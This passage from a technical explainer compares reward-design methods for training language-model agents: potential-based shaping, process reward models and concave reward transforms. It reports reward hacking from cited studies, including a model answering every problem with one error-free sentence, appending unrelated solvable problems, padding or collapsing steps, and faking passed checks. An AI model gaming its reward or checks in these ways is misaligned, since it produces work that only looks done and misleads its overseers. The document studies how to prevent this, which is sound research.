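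Apart from the penalties for errors, these rewards add up to the agent's final progress, and there is no separate pass/fail reward. This is the case in the last row of the table, where a fair gamble over subgoals has no advantage. The 7-billion-parameter model completed every subgoal in 60.0% of test tasks, compared with 48.5% for a model trained with GRPO on final answers alone. Its final answers were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the GRPO model.

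Those figures show no sign of the model settling for easy subgoals. But the two training methods also differed in how they assigned credit to individual actions, so the reward may explain only part of the gain. In a narrower comparison, the rate of full completion was 3.2 points higher when the model was rewarded for changes in progress than when it was rewarded for its level of progress at every step, which counts the same achievement repeatedly.

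Other methods keep the pass/fail reward and use the agent's chance of success as the potential. Zheng and colleagues estimate this chance by averaging the results of all attempts that passed through the same state. A failed attempt can then still earn credit for opening the cabinet if other attempts succeeded after opening it.

With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 75.0% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store, compared with 56.8% under GRPO. The best alternative that also assigned credit to individual steps reached 71.5%, but results varied by several points between runs. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the alternative did slightly better, at 90.2% compared with 88.7%. Zheng and colleagues note that their method lacks the shaping guarantee because it rescales the changes in potential and uses them to adjust the credit for each action, rather than adding them to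 the reward.

Kumar and colleagues train a second component, called a critic, to predict from the work so far whether the final answer will be right. Each stage of the work, such as a search or the reading of its results, earns credit equal to the change in that prediction. The last stage earns the actual reward minus the final prediction. These credits add up to the pass/fail reward minus the initial prediction, so the method spreads credit over the stages without changing the total. But the critic keeps learning during training, and they say the full guarantee holds only as its predictions settle.

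On three question sets that required searching, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 42.2% correctly, compared with 35.5% for the best rival. A test with a smaller model isolated the effect of judging stages separately. Its average score on five question sets fell from 48.0 to 40.9 when each stage's credit also included all later changes in the prediction.

None of these experiments measured gambling, but the arithmetic suggests that crediting changes in the chance of success would teach an agent to gamble more efficiently than GRPO does. The earlier policy gambles a tenth of the time, so its chance of passing is 5%. Choosing the gamble raises that chance to 50%, so an accurate critic gives the choice a credit of +0.45. Choosing the sure plan lowers the chance to zero and gets −0.05. If the gamble then fails, the negative credit goes to later steps, and the decision to gamble keeps its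 +0.45. Under GRPO, a failed gamble makes every step of that attempt less likely, including the decision to gamble.

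## Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) scores the individual steps of a solution, while an outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution. Unlike Kumar and colleagues' critic, a PRM is usually a separate model that trainers build beforehand, and its scores can replace the pass/fail reward.

Whether a PRM removes the reason to gamble depends on what its scores measure. Some PRMs estimate the chance that a solution will succeed in the end, while others judge whether each step is valid.

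### Labelling the steps

To train a PRM, a developer needs solutions divided into steps and a label for each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first large comparison of step labels and outcome labels for language models. Annotators saw a school math problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

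Step-based and outcome-based training led to similar rates of wrong final answers but different rates of faulty reasoning. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, compared with 22.3% for one trained to imitate human solutions. When the final answer was right, the reasoning still contained a mistake 19.8% of the time for the first model and 11.4% for the second. When a PRM helped pick the best of 96 solutions from the imitating model, 14.1% of final answers were wrong and 3.5% of the right ones had faulty reasoning. An ORM did nearly as well, at 14.8% and 4.4%.

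In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels, about 800,000 for 75,000 solutions to competition problems. They mostly showed annotators wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, since these revealed its mistakes. The resulting PRM chose among many solutions from a model based on GPT-4, and its choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an ORM's.

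Lightman and colleagues used the PRM to choose among finished solutions and didn't train the solution-writing model on its scores. This puts less optimization pressure on the PRM than training does, because the scores don't change how the model writes solutions.

Human labels are expensive, so later developers looked for substitutes. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes one method, in which a model finishes a solution many times from a given step and the share of right answers becomes that step's label. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used 15 solutions per problem and 8 continuations per step. If six of the eight continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. Ten-step solutions would require 1,200 continuations per problem.

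Another substitute is a judge model. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on every step. A PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 out of 100 on a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. When the judge could see the right answer, the resulting PRM scored slightly lower, 66.4. The paper found that seeing the answer biased the judge, which passed flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in solutions that didn't. Whether the final answer is correct can therefore affect step labels even when the judge is supposed to assess each step on its own merits.

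### Chance of success or validity of the step

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs that estimate the chance of a correct final answer from PRMs that judge whether a step is correct. A step can be correct without raising the chance of success, or unsound without lowering it.

A PRM that estimates the chance of success still depends on the pass mark. In the ten-check task, it scores the decision to gamble 0.5 and the decision to follow the sure plan 0. Training on labels from sampled continuations would lead to the same scores, because on average four of eight continuations that start with the gamble pass all ten checks, while none that start with the sure plan do. If the labels were instead the average share of checks passed, both decisions would score 0.6.

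Some ways of using these scores make the gamble more attractive than the pass/fail reward does. If a trainer averages the scores for the decision to gamble and for its result, a successful gamble earns 0.75 (the average of 0.5 and 1) and a failed one earns 0.25 (the average of 0.5 and 0). The sure plan scores 0 throughout, so even a failed gamble earns more. Rewarding the change in score at each step, as in potential-based shaping, avoids this.

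A PRM that scores validity can reward a plan independently of its final mark. If every step of the sure plan is sound, the plan earns full marks even though it passes only six of the ten checks. If the labellers consider a hasty rewrite of the database without a backup unsound, the rewrite earns a low score even when it passes all ten, so the agent has a reason to prefer the sure plan. If they consider the rewrite legitimate, both plans earn full marks and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

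Labelling instructions can also reintroduce the pass mark. Uesato and colleagues' definition of a major mistake included any step that ruled out the correct solution unless the model undid it. If a solution must pass ten checks to count as correct, committing to the sure plan is a major mistake because it rules out passing ten, while starting the gamble isn't. That definition suits math problems, where a mostly complete answer is worth little. Lightman and colleagues asked annotators to mark a step as negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, so annotators could reject a reckless step even if it might work.

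The two kinds of PRM can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, though they cautioned that this might be specific to their dataset. A plausible reason is that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer in a simple word problem, so validity and success usually coincide. They differ when a reckless plan often works and a careful one can't reach the pass mark.

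Some newer PRMs learn step scores from final results, which reduces the need for step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does this by assuming that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step. With ten checks and a pass mark of ten, this assumption would place a weak step somewhere in the sure plan and none in a successful gamble. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines outcome labels with fewer step labels, and models how one step can break a line of reasoning and a later one repair it. The step labels could correct some of the bias towards the gamble, but the outcome labels would still favour whatever passed.

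### Penalising the risk instead of the damage

Scoring validity also helps when a gamble can cause rare damage. Under the pass/fail reward, the penalty for destroying the database had to exceed 50.5, because it applies only once in a hundred attempts. A PRM can penalise the risky step itself, which happens in every attempt, so a penalty just over 0.505 is enough. If the PRM recognises the step only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 1.01.

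This also helps under GRPO, where even a huge penalty for the damage left a lone gamble in a group of eight with an average advantage of about +1.3. If the PRM always recognises the risky step and penalises it by more than 1, the gamble earns less than the sure plan even when it passes every check, so its advantage is always −√7, or about −2.6.

For this to work, the PRM has to recognise the danger before anything goes wrong. Most of the published experiments are in mathematics, where an invalid step is a wrong statement or calculation, not an action that could harm a user, so they don't show whether a PRM could identify a reckless database rewrite.

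### Combining step scores into a reward

To compare whole attempts, a trainer has to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. Other methods add the scores, average them, take the lowest, or use only the last.

The table applies these rules to four invented solutions, assuming that the PRM scores each step on its own. The first has four sound steps, each scoring 0.9. The second is the same except for one wrong step, which scores 0.2. The third is the second with six trivial steps, such as restating the question, added to the end. The last is a single sentence announcing that the model will solve the problem.

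| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One of the four wrong | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Wrong solution with six trivial steps added | 8.9 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| One empty sentence | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Adding the scores rewards padding, so the padded wrong solution earns more than twice as much as the sound one. Averaging them almost hides the mistake. The product and the lowest score don't rise when the model adds steps, so padding can't hide a mistake. But any extra step can lower them, so the empty sentence scores higher than every real attempt.

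*Stop Summation* (2025) found that adding step scores made a model more likely to write steps that merely described its thinking and less likely to write steps that tried to solve the problem. The paper recommends basing credit on the lowest step score instead. That rule has limits, since the paper also reports models that shrank their solutions to one step or none. One run that combined checks of the final answer with double-weighted process rewards collapsed after 365 training steps.

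*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, compared averaging the scores with using the lowest one, under otherwise identical settings. With averaging, accuracy fell slightly, to 0.9 percentage points below the untrained model's, even as the reward approached its maximum of 1.0. With the lowest score, accuracy rose and stayed above the untrained model's.

### When saying nothing earns full marks

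Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested what happens when a PRM supplies the whole reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high school students. In one run, the reward was the last step's score from a Skywork PRM that estimates the chance of success. In the other, it was the lowest step score from a Qwen PRM that looks for the first error.

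With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The model had learned to write elaborate solutions that looked promising but were wrong.

To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On problems from the 2025 competition, training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording cut it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% can't have come mainly from right answers if accuracy was as low as on the training problems.

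Tests before training would not have predicted this. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the scores of a larger Skywork PRM and of the Qwen PRM usually changed by less than 0.1. A PRM may be insensitive to style in typical solutions but still vulnerable to the particular style a model learns when trained to raise the PRM's score.

The run with the Qwen PRM failed differently. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so the PRM did not penalise it.

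The same rule removes the reason to gamble, but in the ten-check task it would also reward an agent more for doing nothing than for working carefully. Suppose careful work takes ten steps, and the PRM accepts each one with a probability of 95%. It accepts all ten about 60% of the time, so if a rejected step scores 0, careful work averages about 0.6. An agent that announces a plan and stops scores close to 1.

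Credit for abstaining creates a similar incentive, though a trainer can set that credit below the reward for a right answer. The Qwen PRM gave the empty sentence the same reward as a perfect solution, which is like requiring 100% confidence before answering under the confidence rule.

The Qwen PRM had looked more robust in an earlier test, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to raise the scores of flawed solutions. With the best string, the smaller Skywork PRM's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, while the Qwen PRM's score fell. Taking the lowest score protects against added text, but the trained model gamed it by leaving text out.

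The PRM's scores also depended little on whether a solution addressed the question. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question, the score fell by only 0.07 on average. A model that scores individual steps needs some measure of progress to distinguish a short correct solution from a sentence that does not start solving the problem.

The experiment was a harsh test because the model was small, the problems were hard, and the reward did not depend on getting the right answer. A stronger model might have found real solutions before it found the shortcuts. The medical study got better results from the lowest score, perhaps because its questions are multiple-choice, which makes it harder to avoid answering. A trainer can also require both a right answer and a valid process, so that the empty sentence earns no reward, but this brings back the pass mark.

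### Padding, appended solutions and single steps

Rahman and colleagues tested several ways of turning one PRM's judgments into rewards and saw a different form of gaming with each. Their 14-billion-parameter PRM wrote an explanation and a verdict for every step, then a yes/no verdict on the whole solution. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 17,000 math problems.

The simplest reward was the final verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model learned to attempt the assigned problem, then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case it answered 2.5 to a question about walking speed, when the correct answer was 204, then multiplied a matrix by a number. The PRM gave the whole response 1.0. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

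Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving a reward of 0 to any response that didn't contain exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. A program can check the format, so the model could no longer get around the rule by writing text that the PRM scored highly.

A second reward gave 40% of the weight to the share of steps judged correct and 60% to the final verdict:

0.4 × *k*/*n* + 0.6 × *y*

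Here *k* is the number of correct steps, *n* the total number, and *y* the verdict. The model began splitting simple operations into many steps. It used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 later, with separate steps for restating the notation and repeating simple conversions.

Lengthening a solution from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward by only about 0.02 if two steps are wrong in both versions. GRPO can turn this small gain into a strong incentive to add steps. When the 16 solutions in a group all get the same verdict, their rewards differ only by the share of correct steps. If 15 are equally short and one is longer, the longer one gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, however small the difference in reward.

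This reward also keeps much of the incentive to gamble. If each check corresponds to one step, the sure plan earns 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The fair gamble earns 1 when it succeeds and 0.08 when it fails, an average of 0.54. The gamble's advantage of 0.3 comes entirely from the verdict, which works like a completion bonus of 0.6.

A third method, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, gave each step a reward of 1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in its solution. It then subtracted the average over all steps in the group and summed the results from each step to the end of the solution. The model collapsed its solutions into a single step. Suppose 15 solutions have ten correct steps each and one solution has a single correct step. The average over all 151 steps is about 0.106. Subtracting it from every step leaves each ten-step solution with a total of about −0.06 from the first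 step onward, and the one-step solution with 0.89. *Stop Summation* describes the same bias against solutions with more steps.

A fourth method kept the verdict but didn't use it to reward incorrect steps in solutions with a good verdict or to penalise correct steps in solutions with a bad one. The model again wrote ever longer solutions, because the PRM missed more of the mistakes in longer ones.

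Rahman and colleagues added penalties to the third and fourth methods to control the number of steps. The selective method then averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, while the third method and the final verdict with its format check each averaged about 41%. The mixture of step shares and verdict did worst.

The fixes address gaming of the reward but don't address gambling. The final verdict is a pass/fail reward from a learned judge instead of an answer key, so it favours gambling whenever the judge requires all ten checks to pass. The selective method also starts from this verdict, although its step judgments could withhold credit from a reckless step in a successful attempt.

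### Whether training on a PRM raises accuracy

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that it had trained without a PRM. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives three reasons for not using one. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, according to the report, a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training process.

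DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but concluded that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation. DeepSeek gives no figures for these experiments in its report, and cautions that the failures don't prove the approach can't work. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey of a wider range of studies. PRMs often beat ORMs at choosing among solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes work better.

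Later methods have made progress on each of DeepSeek's objections. Rahman and colleagues trained their model to mark its own steps and used repeated checks by a judge model to label them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest attempts. These updates make it harder for the policy to exploit an outdated PRM, but the step rewards still depend on the pass mark used to label outcomes.

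The best evidence for a benefit comes from Rahman and colleagues. A model trained with their final-verdict reward, including explanations and the format check, averaged 47.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the same model trained on a pass/fail reward that used the correct answers. Some of these benchmarks have few problems, but the PRM-trained model was also ahead on all six when they averaged over 16 attempts per problem. Training with a PRM that gave verdicts without explanations produced only 44.1%, so most of the gain depended on the explanations.

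A fallible PRM could provide a better training signal than an answer key, possibly because it checks the reasoning and can reject a correct answer reached by luck, which an answer key always accepts. If so, the PRM lowered the expected reward for some gambles, although the final verdict still depended on reaching the right answer.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared mixtures of process and outcome rewards in a small model trained on school math problems. The table's last column shows how far ahead of the other plan the fair gamble would be in the ten-check task if the PRM rated both plans equally valid.

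| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Accuracy | Gamble's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | 0.45 |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 0.5 |

The untrained model scored 33.1%. The pure process reward, which gave no incentive to gamble, also produced the best accuracy, so a trainer here would not have had to choose between accuracy and avoiding gambling. But adding a small process reward to the outcome reward lowered accuracy, which suggests the effect of mixing them is uneven or results vary considerably between runs. The success of the pure process reward also contrasts with the Qwen collapse. School problems are much easier than AIME problems, so honest attempts probably earned high scores more often.

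These studies measured accuracy and gaming, not how often a model chose a risky plan over a safe one. The closest evidence is Uesato and colleagues' measurement of how often right answers had faulty reasoning, since some of those answers were lucky. Starting from a model that had seen only a few worked examples, they trained one version on final answers and another on an ORM's scores. The reasoning was faulty in 12.4% of the first version's right answers and 5.5% of the second's. Among models that had first learned to imitate human solutions, the rate was 3.8% after training with a PRM and 3.4% after training with an ORM.

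The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the difference between 3.8% and 3.4% means little. The count also excludes wrong answers, so it includes none of the gambles that failed.

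## Concave transforms of a graded score

A trainer can also score only the final result and pass that score through an increasing concave function *f*, such as the square root, so that each further gain adds less reward than the one before. This can reduce gambling only if the score gives partial credit. A pass/fail reward takes only the values 0 and 1, which *f* turns into *f*(0) and *f*(1). The new reward is the old one multiplied by *f*(1) − *f*(0), plus *f*(0), so plans keep the same ranking by average reward, and the fair gamble, which passes half the time, still beats the sure plan, which never passes.

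The same limit applies within a checklist. If each of the ten checks is pass or fail, applying the transform to each check and adding the results gives a score that is still linear in the number of checks passed, so the transform has to be applied to the total.

### The square root of the ten-check score

Suppose the reward is the square root of the share of checks passed. The sure plan earns √0.6, or about 0.775. The fair gamble earns 1 when it succeeds and √0.2, about 0.447, when it fails. Its average is 0.724, so the agent now turns it down. The most extreme fair gamble, which passes all ten checks with probability 0.6 and none otherwise, averages 0.6. This is the lowest expected reward of any fair gamble, although the same gamble had the highest under pass/fail scoring.

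Even a slight bend is enough to reject fair gambles, as the row for the power 0.9 shows.

| Reward for a share *s* of checks | Sure plan | Fair gamble | Ten-or-none gamble | Two easy checks | Gain from the tenth check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| *s* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *s* to the power 0.9 | 0.631 | 0.617 | 0.6 | 0.235 | 0.090 |
| √*s* | 0.775 | 0.724 | 0.6 | 0.447 | 0.051 |

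A more concave transform also gives some gambles a lower expected reward than the sure plan, even though they would pass more checks on average. Under the square root, a plan that passes either ten checks or two has to pass ten about 59% of the time to beat the sure plan, which means averaging 6.7 checks. That may suit a user who can't tolerate failures, but probably not one who can run the agent again. *CurveRL* (2026), which studies curves applied to success rates, argues that the choice reflects the designer's attitude to risk and that no single curve is best.

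The square root also makes the dangerous database rewrite, which linear credit narrowly favoured, lose to the sure plan. The rewrite now earns 0.722, and no penalty is needed to make it lose. But the calculation still leaves out the risk to the database. The agent rejects the rewrite because its results vary, and would accept the same risk to the records if the chance of a full pass rose from 51% to 61%.

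### The price is paid in easy credit

The square root is steepest near zero, so it penalizes failure but also gives an agent a large reward for doing very little. Passing only two easy checks earns 0.447 of the full reward, compared with 0.2 under linear credit. An honest attempt that passes either every check or none therefore needs a success rate above 44.7% to have a higher expected reward. That threshold is 20% under linear credit and zero under pass/fail.

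In some of the experiments described earlier, models settled for easy credit even though the rewards were not concave in this way. A concave curve strengthens the incentive to settle. Under linear credit, the ambitious redesign, which passes one check when it fails, had to succeed about 56% of the time to beat the sure plan. Under the square root, it has to succeed 67% of the time, so training discourages it for longer. The incentive to finish is also weak, since the tenth check adds about half as much as it did under linear credit.

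The transform's effect on the incentive to fake checks depends on how many the agent has honestly passed. An agent that has honestly passed six checks gains 0.225 by faking the other four, compared with 0.4 under linear credit. An agent that has passed none gains 0.447 by faking the two easiest, compared with 0.2 under linear credit.

### Extreme scores from a learned reward model

Concavity does weaken another kind of gaming, in which a policy pushes a learned reward model to scores far above any in the model's training data. This usually arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of responses and developers fit a reward model that gives each response a score *r*. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve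 that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at *z* = 0. The scores have no upper limit, so a policy can keep raising its reward long after its responses have stopped improving.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a concave transform for these scores from a statement of what training should achieve. RLHF normally maximises the average reward *u* minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the starting model π₀. The best policy for that objective gives each response *y* a probability proportional to

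π₀(*y*) × e^(*u*(*y*)/β)

The trained model should instead respond as the starting model would if it gave only good responses. By Bayes' rule, that means a probability proportional to π₀(*y*) × P(good | *y*). Raising the last factor to the power 1/β lets the trainer control how strongly goodness counts:

π₀(*y*) × P(good | *y*)^(1/β)

The two expressions match if *u*(*y*) = log P(good | *y*). It remains to define "good", and Wang and colleagues count a response as good if people would prefer it to some reference response with score *r*_ref. The Bradley–Terry model gives that probability directly, so the reward becomes

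*u* = log σ(*r* − *r*_ref)

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by about 2.3. With β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A person would see little difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably.

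The log-sigmoid is almost a straight line well below the reference and levels off towards zero above it. It is concave everywhere, so a gamble over scores never has a higher expected reward than getting the gamble's mean score for certain. It also has no lower bound, and a response with a lower score always gets a lower reward.

If the reference is too low, the reward saturates before the responses are good, and if it is too high, every response falls on the straight part of the curve and the transform has no effect. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that".

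They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared its responses with the starting model's, using larger models as judges. At every distance from the starting model, the model trained on transformed scores won more often than the one trained on raw scores. It also produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores. It used two known shortcuts less often, formatting answers as lists to seem helpful and telling people to consult a professional to seem harmless. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than using raw scores.

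The logarithm is also useful when a response has to meet several standards. Adding the logs of two probabilities gives the log of their product, so the total rewards a response for being good in both respects, provided the two judgments are independent. Consider one response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores, measured in log-odds, add up to the same total. The transformed total favours the balanced response, which is about 1.8 times as likely to beat the reference on both.

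### A bounded reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use σ(*r* − *r*_ref) as the reward, with responses from the starting model as references. They recommend a bounded reward, because very large rewards destabilise the critic's predictions of future reward. They also recommend that the reward rise quickly at first and then level off, because high scores are the easiest to game. In their tests, the reward model's preference probabilities tracked an outside judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and less closely above that.

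They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with PPO, a standard algorithm that uses a critic. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, after one pass through the training data. A judge model compared each response with the starting model's, and the win rates are adjusted for length because judges tend to favour longer answers.

| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length relative to the starting model |
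|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clipped on both sides | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 |

A model no better than the starting model would score 50%. Training on the untransformed reward therefore ruined the model even as its reward kept rising. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, a model trained this way wrote about "sculpting celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks".

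These results are good evidence for limiting the reward but weaker evidence for concavity. Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores seen so far is linear at any given moment, and it did nearly as well as the centred sigmoid. The log-sigmoid, which is concave throughout, did much worse than either and ended slightly below the starting model. Clipping also bounds the reward but failed completely, probably because Fu and colleagues clipped scores to within one standard deviation of their running average, so the ceiling rose with the scores. Clipping did reduce gaming when they fixed the ceiling at a score of 5.

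The shape may matter more in longer training. Over a second pass through the data, the win rate of the model trained on rescaled scores declined, while that of the model trained with the centred sigmoid stayed high. Fu and colleagues say that their method does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so the trainer need not stop at exactly the right moment.

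### Below the reference, a sigmoid favours gambling

A sigmoid is concave only above its midpoint. Below the midpoint it is convex, so it rewards gambling. This is because the centred sigmoid gives the probability of beating the reference, which equals the expected value of a pass/fail reward whose pass mark is the reference response, smoothed by disagreement among judges.

In the ten-check task, suppose the reference passes eight checks and the reward is a sigmoid of the number of checks passed minus eight. The table also shows results for a reference that passes four, and for the log-sigmoid as a comparison.

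| Reward | Sure plan | Fair gamble | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, reference at eight | 0.12 | 0.44 | Gamble |
| Sigmoid, reference at four | 0.88 | 0.56 | Sure plan |
| Log-sigmoid, reference at eight | −2.13 | −3.06 | Sure plan |

An agent scoring below the reference gambles under the sigmoid, much as it would under a pass mark. Fu and colleagues limit the problem by taking the reference from the starting model, so the policy begins near the midpoint and moves into the concave part as it improves. They also tried a steeper sigmoid with its midpoint moved well to the right, so the policy started far below it. That model learned slowly and then began gaming the reward. Fu and colleagues did not measure risk-taking, and the flat slope at the start is enough to explain the slow learning.

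The sigmoid also restores a lower limit on the reward. If the reward model scored the destruction of a database at −20 and an ordinary failure at −6, the sigmoid would turn both into almost 0, while the log-sigmoid would keep them about 14 points apart. A trainer needs an upper limit to stop runaway scores, but a lower limit removes the extra penalty for disasters. Fu and colleagues recommend both limits to keep the critic's training stable, but the lower one conflicts with the case for penalising damage.

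### The whole run or each step

When reward arrives during a task, a trainer can apply a concave transform to the total or to each payment, but only transforming the total gives the agent a reason to refuse a fair gamble. Suppose the agent receives 0.1 for each check as it passes. Taking the square root of every payment turns 0.1 into 0.316, so six checks earn 1.90. The fair gamble earns 3.16 or 0.63, which also averages 1.90, because the transform has only rescaled a linear reward.

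Taking the square root of each step's gain in score can also reward the agent for splitting up its progress. If each check is worth 0.1, passing two checks in one step earns √0.2, or 0.447, while passing them in separate steps earns 2√0.1, or 0.632.

Early deep-learning programs for Atari games had a more severe version of this problem. Their designers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable across games. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, point out that in Bowling the agent then got the same reward for knocking down one pin as for ten. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) explains that clipping generally makes the agent maximise how often it is rewarded rather than how much. Clipping each reward is an extreme concave transform that gives full credit for the easiest success.

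Pohlen and colleagues instead applied a function close to the square root to the agent's estimates of future reward. They proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the environment has no randomness, so the proof doesn't cover gambles. When a gamble resolves in a single step, the agent averages the transformed outcomes and leans towards the sure result, although the transform was meant only to stabilise learning.

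In general, no choice of step rewards avoids this difficulty. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They prove that if two such rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, one total must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which is almost always the case. A concave transform keeps the order but isn't just a linear rescaling, so step rewards of this type can't reproduce it.

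Under a concave transform, the value of a gamble depends on what the agent has already earned. Suppose the reward is the square root of the fraction of ten checks passed, and a risky move gains or loses two checks with equal chance. The move lowers the expected reward by 0.131 for an agent with two checks passing, but by only 0.007 for an agent with eight passing. If the reward didn't depend on past earnings, the gamble would have the same expected value in both cases.

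Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, in which only one path leads to each state. They add that a designer would need to know such an environment in detail to use this exception. A language model's output has this structure because its state is all the text so far. A trainer who scores a finished transcript can therefore apply any curve to the score.

For agents that receive rewards along the way, the solution is to add the total so far to the state and pay the change in the transformed total. With the square root, the first check then earns 0.316 and the tenth 0.051, and the payments add up to the square root of the final share. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, use this method with a cap, which counts a run's total in full up to a limit *C* and ignores anything above it. The payment at step *t* is

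min(*R*_*t*, *C*) − min(*R*_*t*−1, *C*)

where *R*_*t* is the total reward up to that step.

They aim to maximise the average result in the worst share of runs, such as the worst fifth, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). They prove that a capped reward achieves this exactly if the cap equals the score that separates the worst fifth from the rest under the best such policy. Nobody knows that score in advance, so the algorithm gradually moves the cap towards the corresponding score for the current policy. A cap fixed at six checks would deter the fair gamble, which would average four under the cap to the sure plan's six, but it would give the agent no reason to pass a seventh check. A moving cap avoids this problem because it rises as the agent's poorer runs improve.

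Unlike most of the training studies described so far, these experiments tested directly whether agents choose safe plans over risky ones. In one game, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time has the highest expected profit, but it leaves the agent with nothing in about 74% of games. If profit above 16 tokens doesn't count, that strategy loses an average of 7.6 tokens.

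Mead and colleagues compared the cap with methods that train only on the worst runs. On the betting game, an agent trained with one of those methods learned to bet nothing, even though sensible bets would have improved its worst results too. In a maze with a short route past a possible guard and a safe route about twice as long, all six agents trained with the cap learned the safe route. Of six trained on the worst runs with PPO, two learned the safe route, one took the risky one and three never learned to reach the goal. Discarding the best runs removes successes from the training data, so the agent can become too cautious to finish the task. A cap keeps those runs as examples of success but gives no extra reward for exceptionally high scores.

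The results depended on the minimum value of the cap. In the maze, when this minimum was high, agents tended to find the short route first and stay with it. The results show that a concave reward can change an agent's attitude to risk, but they come from small simulations and don't show how well this works in language models.

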